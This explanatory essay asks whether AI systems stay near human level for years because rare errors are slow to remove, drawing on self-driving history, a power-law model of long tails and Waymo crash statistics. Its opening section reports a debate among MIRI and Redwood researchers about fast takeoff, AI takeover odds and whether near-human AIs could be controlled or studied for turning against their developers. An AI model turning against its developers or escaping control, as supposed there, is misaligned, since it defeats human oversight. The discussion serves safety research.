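# Rare errors and how long AI stays near human level

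## The argument and the terms it uses

AI systems have tended to learn the ordinary cases of a task years before the rare ones. Driving is the familiar example. Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that an early Waymo car had given him a perfect drive around Palo Alto in about 2014, and that self-driving was still nowhere near done. People tell similar stories about speech and image recognition, where programs matched ordinary people on standard tests but kept making odd mistakes for years. Some people infer from these cases that AI that does AI research will become about as good as a human researcher on ordinary work and then spend years on the rare cases. They count all of that time as a period of roughly human-level AI.

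The length of that period matters for alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. The hardest problems in this research concern systems far more capable than any person. If roughly human-level AI lasts for years, researchers can study it, learn how it goes wrong and use it to help align the more capable systems that follow. If it lasts for a few weeks, they can do very little of this before those systems arrive.

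### A disagreement about timing

In August 2025, several AI safety researchers argued about how long AI stays near human level in the comments under *The Problem*, an introduction to AI as an extinction threat. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superhuman AI. MIRI claimed that AI "vastly outstrips any human's ability" at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, "or very soon afterwards". MIRI added that it would be very strange if this pattern held for every skill AI already has and then broke for novel science and engineering.

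MIRI gave several reasons to expect AI to pass quickly through the human range. Within a year, AI went from never winning a match of the board game Go against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and giving an AI ten times the computing power sometimes only requires connecting ten times as many chips. AI systems can also help improve AI systems, which could speed up further progress. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, an earlier statement of the same view, applies the Go example to science and argues that an AI with general scientific ability would probably far surpass human scientists "immediately, or very soon after its invention".

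In the comments under *The Problem*, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, asked for a citation for the claim. He thought it looked false for Go, chess, mathematics, essay writing, coding, spotting a dog in a picture and buying things on the web. Go fits only if "doing Go at all" means beating one of the thousand best professionals, a meaning he considered cherry-picked. He suggested "typically within 10 years, often within just a few years" as a fair summary of the record. He cared about the sentence because it supports the case for a fast takeoff, meaning that AI moves quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and his disagreement with MIRI about the size of the danger is partly about how fast that would happen.

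Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, conceded that the sentence was "decidedly hyperbolic" and gave dates that count against it. By his account, Go programs could play at some level in 2009 and took about eight years to become far better than any human. Chess programs took about forty years, starting in the mid-1960s. The first usable image recognition program appeared in 2012, and such programs were far better than people by around 2017. AI had been able to attempt essays, code and online shopping since about 2020, and Harms judged it still comparable to humans at these tasks in August 2025, though that judgement is old for this field.

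Harms defended the point behind the sentence. He thinks many people are badly wrong to assume that skilled humans are near the top of the possible range of ability. He also replied that the switch from needing a human to preferring a machine was sudden, when measured by the job somebody wants done. Suppose somebody needs pictures sorted with an error rate below 10%, and skilled people have a rate of about 5%. The best program of 2012 could not do that job. By 2014 or 2015 programs could, and they were immediately faster and cheaper than people, and never tired.

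Harms then offered a milder wording, that once AI is at all competitive with professionals at a task, humans usually can no longer compete "within just a handful of years". Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, answered that this complicates MIRI's whole case. If AIs about as good as people at software engineering, machine learning research and other remote work exist for several years, the far stronger ones arrive in a world that already contains them. By then it would be much more obvious that AI is a very big deal. Researchers could use the human-level systems for alignment work and for protection against stronger ones. They could also run experiments to find out when AI systems turn against their developers and which countermeasures help. Shlegeris added that the human-level systems would probably be somewhat dangerous themselves, though he thought people could probably control them.

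Harms agreed that this was a bad place to exaggerate, but asked whether even three years of near-human AI would change the conclusion. Shlegeris thought it would, having worked through that case and found an AI takeover about three times less likely.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, denied that a slower pace removes the central difficulty. He compared developing AI to raising a dragon in a city. Whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to grow, its owners must at some point rely on what they learned when it was too small to burn the city down. Shlegeris accepted that no test removes all the risk, but replied that the small dragon may resemble the large one in the relevant ways, and that breeders with plenty of time could try many ways of making dragons safe.

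Less time may help than one would guess. Greenblatt thought AI could plausibly spend upwards of half a year to a year at a level where it is at least very helpful for safety work. He also worked through a hopeful case in which a company has AIs that outdo the best human researchers and sincerely try to do what the company wants. He assumed about three million years of AI labour per calendar year, with each copy running at fifty times human speed and a fifth of the labour going to alignment. Two months of that alignment work would roughly equal what 10,000 top experts produce in eight years. He called the error bars very wide, and a contributor on MIRI's side objected that AI labour would help capabilities work at least as much as safety work. Still, if Greenblatt is even roughly right, a human-level period of several years would be far longer than alignment researchers strictly need.

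The thread explains why the duration matters, but it is weak evidence about what the duration will be. Harms gave his dates from memory in a conversation. The participants also timed different things, since MIRI's single year of Go starts with programs already close to professional strength and Harms's eight years start with programs that could merely play.

### Average cases, rare cases and nines

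Harms listed image recognition among the tasks where AI has far surpassed people, while people who argue from rare errors list it among the tasks that AI was slow to finish. Both can be right, because they are thinking of different measurements.

*Average-case performance* is the share of typical cases that a system gets right. A spelling checker that fixes 98 of every 100 typing errors has good average-case performance, and hardly anyone minds the other two. Most benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems, measure average-case performance.

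*Worst-case performance* is how rarely a system fails badly across all the situations it may encounter, including rare ones. Parents judge a babysitter this way. A hundred pleasant evenings do not make up for one when the babysitter forgets a toddler in the bath. Vance drew the same contrast in *Humans are very reliable agents* (2022) to explain why self-driving cars had lagged behind other uses of AI.

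Engineers often count reliability in *nines*. Each additional nine means a tenfold cut in the failure rate, so a system that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. A system that succeeds with probability p has −log₁₀(1 − p) nines. An alarm clock with one nine fails to ring on about 36 mornings a year. With two nines it fails three or four times a year, and with three nines about once every two years and nine months. This progress looks small in percentages, because going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point even though it eliminates nine out of ten remaining failures. Halving the number of failures adds only about 0.3 of a nine.

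The *long tail* is the set of situations that are each rare but together make up a lasting share of what a system meets. At a hotel front desk, most guests want a key or the wifi password. A guest who has locked herself in the bathroom and a guest who has lost a parrot each come along once in several years, but something of this sort happens every week. If ten thousand kinds of odd situation each turn up once in a million cases, together they make up one case in a hundred. In the discussion under *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, one commenter gave the example of a driving program that mistakes a woman holding a bicycle for a woman riding it. He wrote that there are very many possible failures of this kind, but that this does not make any of them likely.

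A *stall* is the time between typical-human parity and human-level reliability on the unfiltered task. Typical-human parity means matching an ordinary person's score on a standard test. "Unfiltered" means nobody has removed the awkward cases. An apprentice electrician has a similar stall if she can wire a new house after a year but needs another five before her employer sends her alone into old ones. Like the apprentice, a system may improve a great deal during its stall.

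The length of a stall depends heavily on which start and end points one chooses. When Patel asked why self-driving had taken a decade, Karpathy rejected the figure. Demonstrations of self-driving go back to the 1980s, and he would call the work finished only when cars drive themselves at such a scale that people no longer need a licence. By that standard, self-driving had taken about forty years by 2025 and was still unfinished. Measuring from human parity on a test to the point when a car is as safe as a human driver in one city gives a much shorter period.

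### The four premises

People seldom write the argument from rare errors out in full. Step by step, it runs as follows.

1. In driving, speech recognition and image recognition, AI matched typical humans on ordinary cases early.
2. AI then took years to become reliable at these tasks, because of rare cases.
3. Research tasks have a similar long tail.
4. While the tail lasts, AI is human-level at research in the sense that matters.

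The conclusion is that the roughly human-level period in research will last for years. This period is when AI is comparable to human professionals at a kind of work, neither clearly worse nor far better.

Premises 1 and 2 are claims about history that can be checked against dates and test scores. Premise 2 also includes a claim about causes. Years may pass between a good demonstration and a reliable product for reasons that have little to do with rare cases. Karpathy himself attributed the small number of Waymo cars on the road in 2025 to cost. If money or regulation explains much of a delay, that delay is weaker evidence of how long an AI researcher would keep making rare mistakes.

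Premise 3 extends the argument from the old tasks to the new one. The argument uses driving as evidence about science and concludes that the human-level period will be long, while MIRI draws on Go and expects a short one. Which conclusion is more plausible depends a good deal on whether research is more like driving or Go. The rules of Go fix everything that can happen in a game, and the result shows who played better. There is no complete list of what can happen on a road. Research seems closer to driving in this respect, though many research tasks have an easy way to check the answer, which a car in traffic does not have.

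Karpathy comes closest to premise 3 in his interview when he discusses software. He called the work on self-driving a "march of nines", in which each further nine takes as much work as the last. He expects the same for serious programming, where one mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people. He tied this to how much harm a failure can do, and exempted casual programming, where little goes wrong if the code breaks. Patel raised an objection he had heard from others, that much of the time spent on self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, which current models already have. On this view, bringing AI to a new kind of work may be more like moving a finished self-driving car to another city. Karpathy was not fully persuaded, because the models still had many gaps.

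Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, made a similar point about everyday errands in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025). He had seen no evidence that more computing power without new ideas would make AI reliable enough for tasks like shopping or planning a wedding. He and Karpathy were giving their impressions of 2025 systems, and neither was talking about research.

Premise 4 depends mostly on the phrase "in the sense that matters". For the uses that Shlegeris listed, an AI has to be good enough to contribute to alignment research and limited enough for people to study and control it. An AI with a long tail of errors could fail either condition. It might get a step wrong in nearly every long project and so contribute little. Or it might be far better than any scientist at most steps and fail only occasionally, so its overseers would usually be dealing with a superhuman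 system. MIRI similarly expects weaker AIs to have "a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills", and for that reason distrusts the idea of a human-level stage.

Even if one of the premises fails, the human-level period could still be long. AI could improve slowly at ordinary research for other reasons, and Greenblatt's figure of half a year to a year does not depend on rare errors. The premises by themselves also don't establish the figure of "years", which comes from the old cases, where human engineers did the work at a human pace. If each nine takes a constant amount of work, as Karpathy holds, then the time it takes depends on how fast that work is done, and in AI research, AI systems could be doing a growing part of it.

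## Why the last errors take the longest to remove

According to premise 2, rare cases explain the years between a good demonstration and a reliable product. The usual explanation is that a system learns from the cases it encounters, and it seldom encounters rare ones. A newly qualified vet, for example, treats hundreds of dogs and cats in her first year, a few tortoises and perhaps one alpaca. She is soon good with dogs, but after ten years she has still seen only about ten alpacas and has never treated some other species.

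### A model of the long tail

Suppose the situations a system can meet are ranked from most to least common, and the situation ranked k occurs with a frequency proportional to k^(−s), where s is above 1. With s = 2, the second situation is a quarter as common as the first, and the tenth is a hundredth as common. A smaller s means a fatter tail. Suppose also that the system correctly handles every situation it has met before and fails on every other. Its failure rate is then the *unseen share*, the chance that the next situation is one it has never met.

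After n samples, the system has probably met most situations that occur more often than once in n samples, and has probably missed most of the rarer ones. The frequency k^(−s) falls to about 1/n at place k = n^(1/s), so the system has learned roughly that much of the list. All the places beyond k add up to a share proportional to k^(−(s−1)). Putting n^(1/s) in place of k gives:

unseen share ∝ n^(−(s−1)/s)

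For s = 2 the exponent is −1/2, so a tenfold cut in the failure rate takes 10², or 100, times as much data. For s = 1.5 the exponent is −1/3, and the same cut takes 1,000 times as much. The table compares the number of samples needed in these two cases with the number needed for a task with no tail, in which 1,000 situations are equally common.

| Failure rate | Samples, s = 2 | Samples, s = 1.5 | Samples, 1,000 equally common situations |
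|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (one nine) | 48 | 830 | 2,300 |
| 1% (two nines) | 4,800 | 830,000 | 4,600 |
| 0.1% (three nines) | 480,000 | 830 million | 6,900 |
| 0.01% (four nines) | 48 million | 830 billion | 9,200 |

If a task has no long tail of rare situations, each additional nine of reliability takes another 2,300 samples, but if it has one, each nine multiplies the total data needed. Long-tailed tasks also look easier at the start, because a few common situations make up most of what happens.

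How long each additional nine takes depends on how fast the data grow. If the amount of data grows tenfold every year, a nine takes two years for s = 2 and three years for s = 1.5, so going from two nines to five would take six or nine years. If the data come in at a steady rate, for example from a fleet of cars that never grows, each nine takes far longer. With s = 2, a fleet that reached two nines in its first year would reach three nines after a hundred years.

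Hutter, who worked at the AI company DeepMind, proposed this model in *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) to explain why the errors of neural networks fall as a power of the amount of data. He called it "totally unrealistic" as a model of such networks but believed it captures a true reason for the pattern. He also found that a thinner tail helps only up to a point, because even if the frequencies fall exponentially down an endless list, each extra nine of accuracy still takes ten times the data.

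The error behaves differently when the list is finite. Hutter applied the model to the first 20,469 words of a book, in which more than half of the different words appear only once. The error followed a power law fairly well for a while, then fell faster because few new words were left. The list of things that can happen on a road is presumably much longer than any book's vocabulary.

Driving data have at least the general shape the model assumes. *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* (2026) cites a Waymo study that identified 11 rare kinds of scene in logs of 6.4 million miles of driving, including flocks of birds crossing the road and motorcycles out of control. Together they made up 0.03% of the data. An extra hour of driving mostly adds more of the common scenes. *Dash2Sim* (2026), a paper on building driving simulations from dashcam videos,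 points out that rare scenes therefore become increasingly expensive to collect.

*Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) found that a variant of the power law fits random variation in how people and automated cars drive, including rare and dangerous deviations, much better than the usual bell curve. That result describes how far drivers stray from normal behaviour, not how often each kind of situation occurs. None of these works gives a value of s for driving, so two or three years per nine is an illustration rather than an estimate.

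### What breaks the model

The least realistic assumption is that a system fails at everything new. A driver who has never seen a sofa on a motorway still brakes for one. This is called generalisation, and if it stays equally good throughout, it lowers the failure rate only by a fixed factor. Suppose a system copes with nine in ten of the situations it has never met. Its failure rate is then a tenth of the unseen share, which gains it one nine, but the next nine still takes 100 times the data for s = 2. For later nines to need less data, the system has to get better at handling new situations as it learns.

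Whether this happens for the rarest cases is uncertain. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) studied how deep networks learn simple artificial grammars in which some rules are much rarer than others. When the networks had to sort sentences into classes, the error fell with the same exponent as in Hutter's model, although these networks do more than memorise. The analysis also predicts that a network cannot work out the rare rules from the common ones. Driving is very different from learning an artificial grammar, because much of what a driver needs in a strange situation is ordinary knowledge about objects and people.

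*A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) argues that, because no amount of driving covers every possible event, driving systems should use common sense to reason about events they have never seen. This approach is not yet reliable. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) introduces a set of rare driving scenes for testing such systems and reports that models do not consistently act on the reasoning they give. Collecting such scenes can also be slow. The researchers recorded over two years to produce a thousand nine-second scenes, or two and a half hours of driving.

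Developers can also choose what a system learns from, instead of waiting for rare cases to turn up. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, calculated how much this helps in the same kind of model. In his example, four situations make up 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of what a system meets in use. If it trains on 20 examples drawn in those proportions, it can handle 97.6% of cases. If each example is equally likely to come from any of the four situations, it can handle 99.7%, which is an improvement of nearly a whole nine without any more data. With only two examples, drawing them in the original proportions works better, and with five, the best plan leaves out the rarest situation. Developers who are short of data therefore have a good reason to neglect rare situations at first.

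Such a plan requires knowing what the rare situations are. Developers partly get around this by searching recordings for anything odd. *nuReasoning* (2026) used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to score clips from driving logs on a scale of 1 to 10. A clip with a strange object got a high score only if the object made the car brake, swerve, wait or otherwise change what it was doing. A search like this makes rare scenes easier to find, but only if a car has already recorded them.

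Developers can also simulate rare cases instead of recording them. *RoboTron-Sim* (2025) trains driving systems on simulated hard cases, such as bad weather and poor light, that are too rare in real recordings. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) warns that programs that generate dangerous scenes may produce only a narrow range of them, and that unrealistic details can make a driving system worse. The field also lacks a standard way to measure how much of the full range of rare cases the simulated scenes cover. Developers have little reason to simulate an event that they have never thought of and that does not resemble anything in their recordings.

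Novikov adds a caution that applies directly to premise 2. Averaging together learners who improve at different speeds can produce the same curve as a long tail of situations. So can training in which some parts of the error shrink much faster than others. He concludes that nobody can identify the cause from the shape of the curve. Even a perfect record of slowing progress in self-driving would therefore not prove that rare cases caused the slowdown. One would have to check whether the failures came from rare situations.

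### Karpathy's march of nines

Karpathy looked at the failures as the head of a team that had to fix them. In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he counted a demo that works 90% of the time as only the first nine. He said that in his roughly five years at Tesla, the team got through "maybe three nines or two nines", with more still to go.

In between, he says, a product runs into many "pockets of behavior that need patching" that never show up in a demo. He is now "extremely unimpressed by demos", though a little less so if he can try one himself.

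Two or three nines in five years is 1.7 to 2.5 years per nine. That is close to the model's two years for s = 2, but the match is weak evidence for the model because Karpathy's figure is a guess from memory and the tenfold yearly growth in data is an assumption.

His rule that every nine takes equal work also measures something different from the model. If "work" meant collecting data at a fixed price, his rule would contradict the model, in which each nine would cost 100 or 1,000 times as much as the one before. The two agree if fleets and tools grow so quickly that every tenfold increase in data takes about the same effort, or if engineers remove a constant fraction of the remaining failures with each month of work. Alyssa Vance stated nearly the same rule in *Humans are very reliable agents*, calling each nine "typically another unit of engineering effort". Neither offered measurements,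 so the rule is best taken as a generalization from the experience of people who have built such systems.

Karpathy expects software to be harder than driving in some ways. Patel said that a human driver makes a mistake about once every 400,000 miles, or seven years, but that a program writing code all day would get through seven years' worth of human work much sooner. A failure rate that is tolerable in a person could therefore mean frequent disasters. Karpathy added that driving is only one of thousands of things people do, while general software engineering is much broader.

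Patel argued that running another copy of a model costs far less than building another car. Karpathy conceded that anything purely digital is "a million times easier" than the physical world, and said he would expect people to adopt it much faster. He also said that law, insurance and public reactions are among the things holding up self-driving, and greater reliability alone does not settle those.

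Karpathy's forecast that working AI agents are about a decade away rests only partly on the march of nines. He meant agents that one could employ like interns. When Patel asked what would take ten years, Karpathy said that the agents of October 2025 were not intelligent enough, could not use a computer properly and did not remember what people told them. Asked why it would take ten years rather than one or fifty, he appealed to intuition from about 15 years of watching AI predictions succeed and fail, and said that on average "it just feels like a decade to me". Much later in the interview, he said that self-driving had reinforced this view. At Tesla's pace a decade would bring four to six nines, although Karpathy did not make this calculation himself.

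### How many nines a human driver has

The length of a stall also depends on how many nines a system needs. Vance estimated the number for driving. The United States has around one road death per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, one decision in 10¹⁰ is fatal, so matching that record takes ten nines. (The post prints 99.999999999%, which is eleven.) Vance compared this with about 99.9% for the best programs at reading handwritten digits, and about 99.997% for text generators that Redwood Research built while studying worst-case performance. At two or three years per nine, going from 99.9% to ten nines would take 14 to 21 years, because it means gaining seven nines.

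Vance called these numbers rough estimates and claimed only that people are many orders of magnitude more reliable however the calculation is done. The count depends heavily on the choice of units. Two of the ten nines come from the assumption of 100 decisions per mile, so a driver has eight nines per mile. The count also depends on which failures are included. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, gives a rate of 190 reported crashes of all kinds per 100 million miles. Counting crashes instead of deaths gives drivers fewer than eight nines per decision.

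Requiring a self-driving car to match a rested driver who watches the road, instead of the average driver, would change little. Readers objected that the average includes people who drive drunk, tired or while texting. Alcohol played a part in 41% of fatal crashes, according to Kalra and Paddock, so removing every one of those deaths would add about a quarter of a nine to the human average.

A more serious objection is that drivers make far more than 100 decisions per mile and can correct most bad ones with a later one. Suppose one decision in a thousand is a dangerous mistake, the driver fails to correct one in a thousand of those, and one in ten thousand uncorrected mistakes kills somebody. This again gives one death in 10¹⁰ decisions, although no step has more than four nines. A car could match human drivers in the same way, with parts that are each much less reliable than ten nines.

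Second chances can make up for an AI system's errors only if the system has a real chance of catching the mistake on a later try. A driver who drifts out of the lane feels the rumble strip and can steer back, but a program that mistakes a white lorry for open sky may repeat the mistake in every frame until it hits the lorry. Tasks in which nothing catches an early mistake, such as long chains of steps without checks, need far more reliability at each step.

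Other readers pointed out that engineers have spent a century designing roads and cars around the mistakes people make. One recalled tests in which drivers steered more precisely with a joystick than with a wheel but crashed more, because they could easily give an extreme command by accident. Some of this progress in safety is recent. Kalra and Paddock report that the American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, which is a fifth of a nine in two decades, and much of the decline came from better vehicles. A self-driving car also benefits from airbags and crash barriers, but nobody designed the roads around its particular mistakes.

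The ten-nines figure therefore measures how reliably drivers, cars and roads work together. Human driving very rarely kills, and a self-driving car has to meet that standard. But a program with 99.9% accuracy on single images is not necessarily seven nines short of it.

A system can also be safer than its accuracy suggests if it holds back when it is uncertain, as a driver slows down on seeing something puzzling ahead. One reader thought that existing programs could reach six or seven nines on handwritten digits if they were allowed to answer "I don't know" to the most confusing 0.2%. Another asked how, since getting a neural network to detect its own uncertainty was still a research problem. The first suggested correcting the program's confidence scores to match how often it is right, then having it abstain when its confidence is below 90%. The second accepted this for digits but doubted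 that it would work on harder tasks without a lot of engineering for each one.

The sceptic may have conceded too much, because an answer given with an accurate confidence of 90% is still wrong one time in ten. Reaching six nines (99.9999%) would require almost every accepted answer to be close to certain. Abstaining also has drawbacks that depend on the task. A program that reads postcodes can pass a smudged envelope to a clerk, but a car in the fast lane has to find somewhere safe to stop.

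### Why rare failures are slow to measure

The standard test for handwritten digits contains 10,000 images, which is too few to show whether a program has six nines. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np), which is 5% when np is about 3. Statisticians therefore use the *rule of three*: after n trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. A perfect score on 10,000 images shows only that the program's failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. To show six nines, it would have to get three million images right in a row.

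Kalra and Paddock did this calculation for cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

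At the time, Google had 55 self-driving cars, which had covered about 1.3 million miles in six years. Paddock said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2016) that even ten million miles would not be enough to draw statistical conclusions about safety.

Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes much longer. If their true death rate were 20% lower than the human rate, the same hundred cars would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take 500 years, to have an 80% chance of showing it. If it were 5% lower, they would have to drive 215 billion miles. Smaller differences take more driving to detect, so the evidence is hardest to get just when a system is passing the human level. This matters for dating a stall, because a system may reach human-level reliability some time before anyone can prove it.

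A larger fleet shortens the wait. In 2025 Patel mentioned thousands of self-driving cars, including Waymo's, and 2,500 cars on the RAND schedule would cover 275 million miles in six months. But developers keep changing the software, and miles driven by an old version are only indirect evidence about the new one. If engineers fix a fault that causes one death per billion miles, they cannot tell from road deaths whether the fix worked until the cars have driven several billion more.

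Developers can learn faster from less serious failures. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, it takes only 1.6 million miles without a reported crash to show that a self-driving car's crash rate is no higher than the human one. But crashes are a good guide to the risk of death only if self-driving cars have about as many minor crashes for each fatal one as people do. One reply to Vance guessed that, in general, people have many more slips and near misses than AI, but AI is more likely to fail spectacularly. If that is right, a self-driving car with few minor crashes could still be more dangerous than a human driver.

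## Autonomous driving

The recent history of self-driving cars is fairly easy to check because American regulators require companies to report the cars' crashes, and one company, Waymo, publishes how far its cars drive.

### From good rides to a driverless service

Google began its self-driving car project in 2009, and the project later became Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Karpathy had his perfect ride around Palo Alto in about 2014. In October 2018, California gave Waymo the state's first permit to test cars with nobody behind the wheel (Hawkins, 2018). Waymo limited these tests to Palo Alto and four neighbouring towns, an area it said it knew well. Getting from a perfect ride in Palo Alto to permission to test cars there without a safety driver, a person behind the wheel who takes over when something goes wrong, took about four years.

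Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It expanded to San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and began limited service in Austin in 2024, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by car insurers.

The service then grew quickly, from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. CBS News listed five cities with driverless rides in late 2025. By November 2026 there were more than ten, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

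Waymo's total driverless miles rose from 22.2 million in June 2024, according to The Verge, to 271.3 million two years later, according to Waymo. The total grew about 3.5-fold a year, well below the tenfold growth assumed earlier to illustrate the long tail. At Waymo's pace, each extra nine in that model would take 3.7 years for s = 2 and 5.5 years for s = 1.5. Waymo also learns from simulations and from driving with people behind the wheel, so driverless miles are only a rough guide to how much data it has.

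According to the California State Assembly, 36 companies have a permit to test self-driving cars in the state with a driver, down from a high of 58, and only six have a permit to test without one. The company Cruise lost its permits for driverless testing and for serving the public.

### Good rides and good drivers

According to premise 1, AI matched typical humans on ordinary cases early. There is little evidence for this in driving. Nobody gave early self-driving cars and ordinary people the same standard test, and one smooth ride shows almost nothing about how safe a driver is. In the cities where Waymo operates, human drivers have an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles. A driver a hundred times as dangerous would still complete more than 99% of 20-mile rides without an injury crash.

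The *disengagement rate*, which is how often per mile the safety driver takes over from the car, might be a better guide to the years with safety drivers. California collects reports of these events every year. The latest reports, announced in the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV)'s *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), cover more than nine million test miles in the year to November 2025.

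Disengagement rates cannot show when self-driving cars match human drivers, however. A cautious safety driver often takes over when the car would have coped, and companies that test on harder streets get worse rates. Ordinary drivers have no comparable rate, because nobody sits beside them ready to take the wheel. The rate also covers a shrinking share of the driving, since nearly half of California's nine million test miles had no safety driver.

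People judge a driver mostly by how rarely something goes badly wrong, so the cars of 2014, which could handle only ordinary traffic, were probably still below human level. They were more like learners who do well with an instructor in the next seat. If the same is true of research, the years an AI spends reducing its rare errors would come before the human-level period.

### Crashes per mile

Waymo compares its driverless cars with human drivers on its safety page. The figures below cover all 271.3 million miles to June 2026 and count every crash that involved a Waymo car, whoever was at fault.

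| Kind of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's cars are about three quarters of a nine ahead of human drivers on injury crashes and 1.3 nines ahead on serious ones.

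A comparison like this depends on the quality of its human benchmark. Waymo builds its benchmark from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its taxis use, and leaves out freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, because dense districts have more crashes.

Waymo also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver crashed after 100 miles. A driverless taxi that hits another car after 100 miles has done as badly as either of them. Counting crashes for human drivers but crashed vehicles for Waymo would make the taxi look twice as dangerous as they are.

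Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for crashes that people never report to the police. American regulators estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, which would make the true rate 47% higher than the recorded one (1/0.68 ≈ 1.47). Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag crashes or serious injuries, so people probably look slightly safer on those measures than they are.

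The figure for serious injuries is the least certain because it is based on only about three crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. The true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%. Waymo also counts a crash as serious only when a police report confirms it, and lists it as unknown if the report has not arrived, so a few may be missing. The record is still too short to assess deaths alone, since human drivers would have had only about three fatal accidents over the same distance at the national rate in the RAND calculation.

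IIHS independently reached a result similar to the company's own. Its researchers used crash reports that self-driving companies sent to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, from 2021 to 2024. At the time, companies had to report even trivial events, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. The researchers removed duplicates and cases where the automation was off or no real crash had happened, then judged whether an ordinary driver would have reported each remaining crash to the police. They counted a crash that set off an airbag, but not one in which somebody complained of pain and then left.

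Only 22% of the 736 remaining crashes passed this test. Driverless Waymo cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. For injury crashes the reduction was 81%, very close to Waymo's own figure.

The results varied between cities. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that uneven reporting to the police may explain the San Francisco figure. This is plausible, because Waymo's own data show 90% fewer injury crashes there, and drivers are more likely to report a crash that injures someone.

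IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than that of human drivers. That figure means little because Waymo had driven only 14,000 driverless miles there by June 2024. By June 2026, it had driven 21 million, with 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes has hardly changed as its fleet has grown. It was 82% at about 170 million miles and 82% again at 220 million (Waymo, 2026). The software may still have improved over that time. About half of the roughly 183 injury crashes in Waymo's record are collisions in which the front of one vehicle hit the back of another. Waymo's cars have 48% fewer of these than human drivers do, but they run into the vehicle ahead 91% less often, according to Streetsblog USA's report on the IIHS study. Most of those that still happen are probably other drivers running into a Waymo car. Even a perfect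 driver would have some of these crashes, so the crash rate is no longer a good measure of how well the software handles rare situations.

### Where the cars can drive

A human driving licence covers nearly any road in any weather. IIHS describes Waymo's cars as Level 4 on the standard scale of automation, which means they need no human supervision under certain conditions. A Level 5 car would need no supervision under any conditions, but no such car exists.

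Waymo's safety record covers a fairly narrow range of conditions. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that it comes from city roads that Waymo had mapped in advance. The cities in Waymo's comparison also have very little snow. The record can show that the cars are safer than human drivers in central Phoenix, but not how they would do on a farm track in Vermont in January.

Remote workers also help the cars, so the crash rates reflect the performance of cars and remote staff together. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* reports that a Waymo car stopped behind a school bus in January 2026 and then drove on because a remote worker had wrongly confirmed that there were no children. In other cases, remote workers presumably correct the car's mistakes.

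A fleet can also fail without hurting anyone. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stalled at dark traffic lights, where human drivers may hesitate but usually drive on. HeadTopics reports that the cars delayed one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes and that workers had to retrieve at least 63 of them manually.

### Failures that came back after a fix

Waymo's fleet drives more than four million miles a week. An event that happens once every 400,000 miles, more than many people drive in thirty years, therefore happens to the fleet about ten times a week. Waymo has issued recalls over several such situations. Recalling a driverless car usually means updating its software, without returning the car to a garage.

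School buses are the clearest case. American drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Georgia drove around one. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo said that cars that had stopped, or were stopping, for a bus would set off again before the bus had turned off its lights or folded away its stop sign.

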